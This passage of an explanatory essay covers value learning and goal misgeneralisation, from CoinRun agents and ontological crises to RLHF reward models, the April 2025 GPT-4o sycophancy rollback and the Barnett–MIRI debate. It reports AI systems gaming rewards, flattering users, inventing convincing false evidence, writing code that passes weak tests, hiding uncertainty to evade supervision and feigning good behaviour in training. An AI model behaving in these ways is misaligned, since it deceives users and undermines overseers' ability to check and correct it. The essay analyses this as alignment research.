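Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level went on to find coins anywhere in the level. The maze agent needed more variation, and kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. Both remedies also required someone to know which feature to vary. This is easy for the coin, but an ambitious learner would need examples that separate features people have never seen apart.

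Brown and Young (2026) studied the question on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned a single goal, and another 96 learned two goals in sequence. The researchers then tested each of the 108 agents in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first across 100 runs. Some objects had colours or shapes that no agent had encountered in training.

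The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though they had never had to choose between objects like these in training. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and used the noisy rationality formula to predict choices from the scores. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the object chosen more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

These preferences depended on the agent's earlier training as well as its last goal. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Features of the first goal still attracted the agent somewhat after it had trained on a second goal without them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more, and the new one less, than it otherwise would have, so reversing the order of training could change its final preferences considerably. Brown and Young report that a simple model of the training process predicts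 much of this, including for kinds of training it was not fitted to.

The result resembles the prices that students gave for wine and keyboards in Ariely and colleagues' experiments, which were orderly but started from an arbitrary number. Consistent choices in a new situation are therefore weak evidence that a system has learned the intended goal. Designers might be able to predict such choices in advance, which is encouraging, but so far only for agents in toy mazes whose objects differ in colour and shape.

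### Concepts that no longer fit the world

In the smiling and contentment example, the learner at least had the two relevant features to weigh. A more capable system may come to describe the world in terms that leave out the things people said they valued.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an *ontological crisis*, in which an agent changes its ontology, the set of things and states in its model of the world, and its goal is no longer well defined. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, so its goal no longer determines which states are good. Defining the goal in terms of sensor readings could avoid the crisis, since the sensors stay the same, but designers care about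 the room, and an agent with that goal might tamper with its thermometer.

De Blanc translates each state in the new model into a state, or a mixture of states, in the old one, and gives it the old state's utility. A program searches for the translation with the smallest total mismatch between the two models' predictions. It translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there, translates the result back and compares it with the new model's own prediction. It does the same in the other direction and for what the sensors would show.

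He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers it has five. The best translation from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It treated the new middle position as a roughly equal mixture of the old second and third. The agent therefore still goes to the right-hand end. If the old positions had been worth 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, the new middle one would be worth about 0.4.

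This seems right for the corridor, but the translation depends only on how the two models make predictions, not on why the designers wanted the agent to stand there. In the old corridor, the right-hand end was also three steps from the left. In the new one these are different places, and an agent whose designers cared about the distance from the left should stop one step short of the end. De Blanc mentions that answer as a less plausible possibility. He presents his method as a starting point and describes it as ad hoc, and it works only for models with few states.

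Wentworth argues that the difficulty arises even for an ideally rational person, because people value latent variables in their own models of the world. They see light and hear sound, and from these they infer trees, other people and happiness. They want the happiness to be real, not just to believe in it. But "happiness" gets its meaning from their model, and an AI system with a better model may have nothing that corresponds to it. Wentworth's *pointers problem* is to specify, in a form that a machine could use, which things in the world, if any, a person's concepts refer to.

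He describes a system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world a genocide is going on in a remote country, but the pictures don't show it, so she ranks that world as high as the others. She ranks worlds low if mass graves appear on the news. The system concludes that she wants mass killings to stay out of the news. It could describe its plans to her instead, but she cannot foresee everything they would lead to, and some may involve ideas she doesn't have, just as someone in the Middle Ages had no idea of genetic engineering.

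Some concepts should survive a change of model. Wentworth thinks that even an alien would notice what trees have in common, because examining one tree helps to predict others. Ghosts probably correspond to nothing. Demski's example of depression falls in between. People talk about it as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a group of problems that reinforce one another. An AI system that tracked each problem separately might have no use for the word "depression", even though its users wanted to be rid of the condition. It should not just convince them that they were cured, and adopting their cruder model would make it worse at helping them.

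Wentworth would look for a correspondence between the two models. Demski doubts that this is quite what a person should want, because there may be no good translation and people may have views about which translations they would accept. He proposes that the system use whatever model tracks the condition best by the person's own standards of evidence. Someone might reasonably trust an outstanding psychiatrist to recognise depression better than she can, and could come to trust a machine on similar grounds. This avoids imposing a translation, but the learner must also infer people's standards of evidence as well as their values, and people can be mistaken about both.

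### Extending a concept

Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour does not determine values, has since worked on *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept sensibly to conditions where its old definition breaks down. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an AXRP interview with Filan, he treats a car in a new colour and changes in physics as extremes of the same problem. The car is obviously still a car, but temperature has at least two modern successors: a quantity in physics that relates energy to entropy, and the feeling of being hot or cold.

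Armstrong's moral example is the sentence "all men are created equal", which he thinks leads fairly directly to votes for women, although its writers did not intend that. The example supports his view that such extensions can succeed, but it is less useful as a guide to making them, because the people who judge this one to be direct already accept its conclusion. Armstrong does not believe that there is a true essence of human values to discover, so he sees no theoretical guarantee that extrapolation will work or that it will fail. He thinks this is mainly a question for experiments.

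One of Armstrong's examples uses pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and of unsmiling people with the word "sad". A system that learns to edit the writing can produce an unsmiling face marked "happy". Armstrong wants the system to notice that the expression and the word no longer match, and to form a candidate goal for each. In principle there are countless candidates, since every curve of every letter is also a feature. He and his colleagues found that unlabelled examples from the new conditions narrow down the candidates, because they show which features vary separately.

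Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested this on the game with the misplaced coin. After ordinary training, their system explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward. It compared what it saw with the rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training and formed two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. One version of the agent then pursued the average of the two. For another, a person looked at one picture representing each goal and picked the right one. The researchers tested the trained agents on 50,000 levels:

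| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves to the right, jumping at random | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Pursues the average of the two goals | 65.42% |
| Pursues the goal that a person picked | 71.70% |

The agent with ordinary training barely beat one that ignored the coin. The last agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, so it seems to have been pursuing the coin. A single answer from a person helped a lot here, but that was because the system had already narrowed the possibilities to two and could show the difference in a picture.

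Armstrong and colleagues conclude that goal misgeneralisation is solvable and that their method could scale to a full solution. Results from one game are weak evidence for this. The algorithm is proprietary, the team that developed it also ran the test, and the best agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The agents could also explore the new conditions before anything depended on their actions, but a system deciding whether to introduce a new technology to the world might not have that chance.

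### When people's own judgement gives out

Even a learner that knew exactly how people would judge every new situation could be relying on unreliable judgements. Wei, who proposed learning values in two stages, says in a comment on *What is ambitious value learning?* that people themselves would have problems with distributional shift. Their judgements developed in ordinary life, and in very different conditions they may be no more reliable than a CoinRun agent's choice of where to go.

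Their verdicts may also depend on which arguments they hear first, as Shah accepted in the same discussion. A system that helps people think about unfamiliar questions has to present the considerations in some order, so it may partly determine the values it is supposed to discover.

A system that searches for whatever people would rate highest makes matters worse, because it favours the options people are worst at judging. Suppose it considers 500 familiar plans that are each worth 0, and 500 unfamiliar ones that are each worth −1. People's ratings of familiar plans are off by about 0.1 in either direction, and their ratings of unfamiliar ones by about 1. Among 500 ratings, the largest overestimate is typically about three times the usual error. The best-looking familiar plan will seem to be worth about 0.3 and the best-looking unfamiliar one about 2, so the system picks an unfamiliar plan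 and gets −1. Demski discusses an extreme version called "siren worlds", which are futures that look wonderful to anyone inspecting them because the system selected them for that.

There is a good case for more confidence in people's judgment. Explicit reasoning has served them well in conditions very different from those in which it evolved, and people who take time to think can often tell that a question is beyond them. Intuition and reasoning can also check each other, as when a person rejects a grand political theory because it calls for a massacre. These checks are far from perfect, since people have also followed such theories. People have also mostly faced arguments from other people, not from a system that can search millions of arguments for the most persuasive one.

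Several proposals would define a person's values as what she would conclude with more help, such as after hearing AI systems debate the question or consulting many assisted copies of herself. Demski connects debate with Armstrong's hypothesis that any truly terrible future has some flaw that would lead a person to reject it if it were explained to her. If so, a thorough search for objections would protect people from siren worlds. The hypothesis is plausible for a future with a hidden genocide, which a critic could point out, but harder to assess for futures that people do not yet have the concepts to criticise.

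Wei also suggested asking a machine that is very good at philosophy, "What is my utility function?" That would work only if the question has an answer before anyone reflects on it.

### Staying uncertain and asking

A common response is that a system need not settle such questions alone. It can keep several hypotheses about what people want, avoid drastic actions on which the hypotheses disagree, and ask people. Plaut defends a version of this in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. He imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on uncluttered worktops and now finds a vase in the way. The robot's training doesn't settle whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. Designers could add vases to the training data, but they can't foresee every object, and the world keeps changing. Nor can people supervise every action of many machines. Plaut therefore wants machines to recognise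 unfamiliar situations themselves, ask for help, and do something safe until it arrives.

A system can act cautiously without any answer from a person. Suppose the weights on smiling and contentment are unknown but sum to 1. A future in which everyone smiles without being content could be worth anything from 0 to 1, while one in which people have both features to a degree of 0.8 is worth 0.8 whatever the weights are. A cautious system can safely choose the second future. But this approach keeps the system to familiar combinations, and ambitious value learning was supposed to find improvements beyond them. Doing nothing isn't always safe either, since a driverless car that stopped on a motorway could cause a crash.

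The formal version of asking is called an *assistance game*. A person and a machine try to maximise the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has a reason to watch her, ask her questions and let her stop it. A simple case shows how strong this reason is. Suppose the machine has a plan that is worth 1 if it has understood her correctly, which has probability p, and −1 otherwise. It can go ahead, or let her approve or veto the plan, in which case she makes the wrong decision with probability e.

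value of going ahead = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

value of letting her decide = p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e

If p is 0.6 and she never errs, letting her decide is worth 0.6 and going ahead is worth only 0.2. Letting her decide is worth more whenever e is less than 1 − p, so the machine defers as long as it estimates that she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

That rule is sensible if the machine's probabilities are right. A system that is right 98% of the time would do harm by always deferring to someone who is right 90% of the time. But the machine calculates p with its behavioural model, and a wrong model can make it confident in a wrong answer.

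Alice, who put off her paper until the ninth day, shows how this could happen. After six idle days, with β = 3, a learner that attributes her delay to random noise reaches odds of about 48 to 1 that she does not care about finishing. Suppose it could clear her afternoon so that she can write, which would be worth 1 if she cares and −1 if she doesn't. If it assumes that people answer such questions wrongly 5% of the time, it gains nothing by asking her whether she wants to finish. Even if she told it so unprompted, the odds would fall only to about 2.5 to 1 against her caring, and it would still leave her afternoon alone. By the eighth day the odds are about 170 to 1, so further observation has made the learner more confident in its mistake and harder for her to correct.

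One answer is that the learner should have been less sure of its behavioural model. Suppose it had initially given a 10% probability to Alice being a procrastinator who cares about the paper but relaxes on 95% of days, and had split the rest equally between its original two hypotheses. After six days it would still give a probability of about 20% to her caring, well above her 5% chance of answering wrongly, so it would ask her and act on a yes. After eight days the probability would still be about 19%. A modest allowance for one more kind of error keeps the learner open to correction, but this works because the extra hypothesis describes what Alice is really doing. If her delay had a cause that none of the learner's hypotheses included, the learner would again attribute it to something else.

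Another approach is to have the machine ask whenever a situation looks unfamiliar, however confident it is in its model of the person. Experiments have given this limited support. Plaut describes 2026 work with his collaborators in which a CoinRun agent could hand control to a more competent mentor for the rest of a level, and had to do well while asking as seldom as possible. Two established ways of detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than deciding at random, at the start of a level, whether to ask. One compares the outputs of several networks, and the other measures how far an input lies from the training data. Plaut suspects that a small coin in a new place is too subtle a change for them to detect.

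The two best methods were simple. In one, the agent asked for help when it had no clear favourite among its possible actions. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, so the longer it took, the more likely it was to get help. Plaut points out that the second method works only because running to the wrong end of a CoinRun level does no harm in itself. If the wrong goal were dangerous, help would often come too late. He describes the success of all the methods as moderate at best.

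He also considers the objection that a machine with bad goals would hide its uncertainty to avoid supervision. He accepts that it probably would, but says his proposal is part of a training process meant to produce machines that are unsure of their objective and so want to ask, not a way to catch machines that already have bad goals.

Demski, like Armstrong and Mindermann, notes that a system that is uncertain about people's values can have an incentive to change them, and it could do so through the questions it asks. Someone who has never considered whether smiling matters apart from contentment may form her view while answering, and the wording of the question could influence it.

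How useful a person's answer is also depends on the kind of novelty. The CoinRun system needed a person to choose once between two pictures, and that person knew that the coin was the point of the game. Demski imagines someone whose whole morality rests on keeping the ghosts of her ancestors happy, and who then learns that there are no ghosts. She might keep her old rules against lying and murder, drop everything she had justified by the ghosts and keep only her enjoyment of beauty and dancing, or try to work out which rules she would have come to accept anyway. If a system asked her that day what she valued, she could answer, but she would not trust her own answer.

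## What language models trained on human judgements show

Companies that build AI assistants already collect human judgements on an enormous scale. They first train a language model to predict text, then ask people to judge its answers and train it further to give answers that people would rate highly. This second stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), infers what people want from what they choose, although nobody designed it to discover everything they value. Hundreds of millions of people use the resulting assistants.

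### How comparisons become scores

In the commonest version, a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. Developers usually assume that scores lead to choices according to the Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

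Here r(A) is the score of answer A. The formula is the noisy rationality model for a choice between two options, with β set to 1. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, A's score should be 1 higher than B's, as with the driver who eased off 73% of the time.

Training adjusts the network's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose the network currently scores A at 2 and B at 0, which implies that raters will choose A 88% of the time. If a rater chooses A, the penalty (minus the logarithm of the probability) is only 0.13, and the scores barely change. If she chooses B, the penalty is 2.13, and training moves the two scores closer together. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding 10 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged.

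Raters will never see most of the answers that the reward model has to score. The model scores them by the features they share with answers that people have rated, so it can go wrong in the same way as the learner that had never seen smiling without contentment. If good answers in the training data also tend to be long, the reward model may come to reward length. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which a language model exploited a reward model based on upvotes from the Stack Exchange websites by writing longer answers of lower quality.

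Wen and colleagues distinguish the *oracle reward* (what developers truly want), the *human reward* (the verdict of people with limited time) and the *proxy reward* (what the computer calculates). More comparisons bring the proxy closer to the human verdicts without bringing those verdicts any closer to what developers want, because the Bradley–Terry formula treats every wrong verdict as a random error.

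A reward model is much less ambitious than the utility function that Shah described, because it scores an assistant's answers rather than whole histories of the world. Developers also stop well short of maximising the score. They train for a limited time, usually penalise the language model for drifting far from where it started, and combine the score with other signals. If the trained model turns out badly, they can withdraw it.

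### A flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

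OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

This can happen without anyone changing their mind about an answer. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. If the ratings count half as much as the primary signal, the frank answer totals 1.15 and the flattering one 1.05. With equal weights, the totals are 1.3 and 1.5, so the flattering answer wins.

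OpenAI's tests before the release did not reveal the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version responded well. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial could not have been much of a check, because it measured users' approval, which the new training signal had also rewarded. If people systematically overrate flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. The testers were using a different standard. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records how an answer strikes someone at the time, but advice about a marriage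 or a job may take months to prove good or bad. Marklund and colleagues found a related problem when people compare short clips of behaviour.

OpenAI also says that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. So the users whose approval it was measuring were also asking the model new kinds of questions.

This is one company's early assessment of its own failure, and it lists several changes that may have contributed. It doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it is good evidence that users' approval can mislead the developers of a deployed system. The episode is also mildly reassuring, since OpenAI recognised the fault within days, partly from users' feedback. People can often see a pattern across many conversations that they miss in a single pleasant answer. They would have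 less chance to do so if the system's mistakes were hard to see or impossible to reverse.

### Wrong answers that look right

Wen and colleagues studied errors that, unlike flattery, people miss even when they are looking for them. They compared evaluators' judgements of a language model's answers before and after RLHF.

In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program to solve a problem. Both tasks have known correct answers. The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. They had too few human verdicts for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They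 chose this rule because their evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students with programming experience then judged the answers, without knowing which version of the model had produced them. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. Correctness barely improved with training, but approval rose:

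| Training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only cases in which both versions of the model were wrong. The evaluators worked at least as hard on programs from the trained model, spending 558 seconds on average compared with 540 and writing slightly more tests. The trained question-answering model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model's code was tangled and hard to read, so people relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them.

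The programming reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one evaluator and another and 0.49 between their verdicts and actual correctness. By this measure the reward was nearly as good a proxy for an evaluator as a second person, but training the model on it still made people worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the answers improved, and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

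The experiment had serious flaws, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code and found that the reward models never received the passage that each question was about, so they could reward a plausible argument but could not check it. The code also cut the passages given to the language model so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. If the model answered the remaining 12–14% correctly and guessed the others, it would get at most about 57% right, so it had little to gain from trying to be accurate.

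Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but used a newer language model and gave both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the passages again but kept the newer model and their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. It did not fall as the reward rose, although it had in the original setup. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, test the other reward model, or correct and rerun the programming experiment, where the code had also truncated about a third of the problems. The original paper's first author told them that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either, but Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help.

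The flaws identified in the critique make the original figures a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The critique suggests that these flaws inflated the figures, but it does not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. In the corrected experiment, the reward model could consult the passage, so it could reward the language model for finding the right answer. An ambitious value learner would often have no such passage. If it proposed a new way to organise an economy, raters would see its argument but have few means of checking it. That situation is closer to the original setup, where the passage was missing by accident, than to the corrected one. However, the failure to reproduce the effect with a newer model suggests that missing information does not always lead models to mislead people.

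### Whether language models already know what people value

Language models make mistakes, but they also show common sense about what people want, which many people once expected to be very hard to achieve. If someone asks for help getting her mother out of a burning building, a modern assistant will not suggest throwing the mother out of a window. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) uses this kind of common sense as its main evidence that a large part of the alignment problem has turned out to be easier than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had suggested.

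Matthew Barnett distinguishes three things an AI system might do: understand human values without giving anyone access to what it knows, provide an explicit function that people could consult to find out how good an outcome is, or care about producing good outcomes. He argues that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was well on the way to providing the explicit function. People could ask it which of several outcomes was best, and it would answer in plain words almost as reliably as an average person. He expected later models that handle images as well as text to be good enough for this purpose. Designers would still need to make a more powerful system pursue the outcomes that the function rated highly.

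Barnett supports his reading of the history with earlier work from MIRI. Soares wrote in MIRI's value learning paper that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, which he called fairly realistic for a fictional picture of AI. The broom floods the room because Mickey's instruction leaves out most of what he wants. Barnett points out that language models usually do what people mean, not just what they literally say.

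Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied that he had never expected a superintelligent machine to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting the machine to prefer the right goal. Human values are complicated, so that goal has to include a lot, and a machine can predict those values accurately without adopting them. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might use the bearings if anyone could build it, but is hard to build for other reasons.

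Rob Bensinger, then also at MIRI, gave a reason for treating knowledge and preferences differently. If a system has false beliefs about economics, its predictions fail and training corrects them, but having the wrong goal need not make its predictions any worse. One reader objected that developers can punish bad behaviour in training just as easily as false predictions, and can make the training examples as sensitive to human morality as they like. Bensinger answered that a system with some unrelated goal might work out that behaving well in training would serve that goal. Training would then not favour a system that had the intended goal over one that didn't.

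Barnett protested that he had never accused MIRI of thinking that machines would fail to understand people. He was talking about having a function that designers could use. Another participant summarized his point as a short program, "now call GPT and ask it what's good", and Barnett accepted the summary as fair. A critic answered that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up, and nobody would call that progress on alignment. The comparison is not quite fair, as others in the discussion said, because a stranger knows little about the decision and is too slow to consult about each step, while a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision.

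Much of this argument concerns a different problem from the one ambitious value learning is meant to solve. Shah separated defining what a system should maximise from getting the system to maximise it. Barnett's claim is about the definition, while Yudkowsky and Bensinger's replies are mostly about making the system motivated by it. Their replies could therefore be entirely right without making Barnett wrong.

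Soares replied that the hard part of specifying values is picking out concepts that remain good when a powerful system optimises for them. Even sensible answers to ethical dilemmas, such as calling an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, do not contain that information. He did not think that ordinary people could supply such concepts directly either, but careful people might do it indirectly, by having the system rely on what they would conclude under good conditions. If this approach were reliable, Soares thought, value learning would not be especially hard. But he did not want a language model to stand in for the people, because small errors in modelling their reasoning might grow into large differences in what they would finally want.

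Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement. He quotes an old essay by Yudkowsky about the burning building, which describes the difficulty as capturing all the judgements that "you would make". An average person's judgements would seem to meet that description. One reader of the whole exchange thought that Barnett used "human values" to mean roughly what people say when asked, while MIRI meant something closer to what people would want if they knew more and had thought for much longer.

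### What agreement with people would have to establish

Ambitious value learning needs something close to the second sense, because its purpose is to do better than people. Agreement with an average person is good evidence that a model can be a competent assistant, but much weaker evidence that it has learned a function that a system could safely maximise. A model whose judgements about the smoker who wants to quit match most people's will share any mistakes they make about him. To support the ambitious aim, the model's judgements would have to be better than people's, and people would need some way to tell that they were better.

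They would also have to remain accurate when a system searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose a model's verdicts match those of careful judges on 99.9% of a million plans, but it gives its top rating to 1,000 terrible plans as well as to the 100 excellent ones. A test on randomly chosen plans would rarely reveal a mistake, yet a system that picked one of the top-rated plans at random would choose a terrible one about 91% of the time. These proportions are invented, and the real ones might be much better. They depend on how often a model gives terrible plans its top rating, which a high score on familiar dilemmas does not measure.

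Soares suggested testing a model's originality by training it only on text from before 1991, leaving out the writings of people concerned with these questions, and asking it what a superintelligent machine should do. He did not expect the models anticipated at the time to answer that the machine should be directed at values indirectly. That answer would be some evidence that a model could think about the subject in a fairly deep and new way, but Soares noted that it would not prove the model's own picture of people was good enough to use.

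The pessimists also need evidence to show that the definition remains out of reach. A language model that can give the right answer but acts badly would support Yudkowsky's point about motives, but it would not count against Barnett's function. Better evidence would be a model whose judgements match people's on ordinary cases but go badly wrong once a system optimises against them. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment has roughly this structure, since the proxy agreed with evaluators about as well as they agreed with each other. But that proxy was a pair of simple tests, not a model's considered judgement of what is good, so the experiment is weak evidence about how Barnett's proposal would fare.

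Modelling "an average person" also hides a great deal of disagreement. Suppose 70% of raters come from a culture that values frankness and prefer a blunt answer 90% of the time, while the rest come from one that values tact and prefer a gentle answer 90% of the time. Overall, the blunt answer wins 66% of comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry formula scores it 0.66 higher. Within each group, the gap is 2.2, in opposite directions. The reward model's scores therefore represent a mild preference for bluntness that no rater holds. The model predicts the overall vote perfectly, so testing it against that vote would not reveal the problem. One remedy is to give the network information about who is asking, but someone must then decide when an assistant should follow local custom.

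OpenAI's first post about withdrawing a GPT‑4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week "across every culture and context", and that no single default could capture all their preferences. Letting people adjust an assistant's manner is part of the answer, but this works less well for choices whose results everyone must share, such as how to run a city.

Wording raises a similar difficulty. A function that scores outcomes should give the same outcome the same score however someone describes it, but people's judgements sometimes change with the description. They may favour a treatment when they hear how many patients it will save and reject it when they hear how many will die. A model cannot match both of these answers and also score the treatment consistently. When testers find such a conflict, they must decide which description brings out what people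 really value, and they cannot decide this by measuring how well the model agrees with people's answers.

### Values in writing

Alongside ratings, developers use documents that describe in ordinary language how an assistant should behave. OpenAI says its document, the Model Spec, gives a clearer view of the company's aims. When OpenAI sets up its reward signals, one factor it considers is whether answers follow the Model Spec. Its expert testers also use the document when they try out a new model.

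Anthropic publishes a similar document for its Claude models and calls it a constitution. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers using written principles that anyone can read and criticise. Its judgements replace some of those that human raters would have given, and the reward model can still learn from these comparisons in the usual way.

Such documents do not contain a utility function. They don't assign a number to each outcome, and they mostly concern how an assistant should treat the people it deals with. They do contain what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, and OpenAI's account of the withdrawn update makes several of them explicit:

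- People can approve of an answer that is bad for them. The Model Spec discourages sycophancy, even though some users reward it.
- How a person's dealings with the assistant develop over time matters, as well as whether each answer pleases them.
- The judgement of a few experienced testers can outweigh favourable figures from a larger number of users.
- An assistant should respect different values and experiences, and should be honest and supportive.

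Users' behaviour could not have supplied the first of these judgements. OpenAI made it, and wrote that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly. Most people would probably agree with OpenAI about flattery, but they might agree less about when an assistant should support someone's plan and when it should argue with them. OpenAI acknowledges that even desirable qualities like being supportive can have unintended side effects.

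Written principles depend on the ability that impressed Barnett. An instruction to be supportive without flattering people works only because the language model can interpret it much as people would. If a company can now describe its aims in a few thousand words of English and get roughly the behaviour it intended, communicating those aims is much easier than it seemed when Soares wrote about value learning.

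The April update shows that a model can understand a document and still fail to follow it. OpenAI had already discouraged sycophancy in the Model Spec, but the trained model flattered people anyway because the combined reward signals favoured it. The company concluded that stating its goals was not enough without strong tests. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block releases over behavioural faults even when the metrics looked good. Those tests will catch the faults that somebody has thought to look for. To catch others, OpenAI says it will give more weight to people who spend time with a model and notice that something seems wrong.
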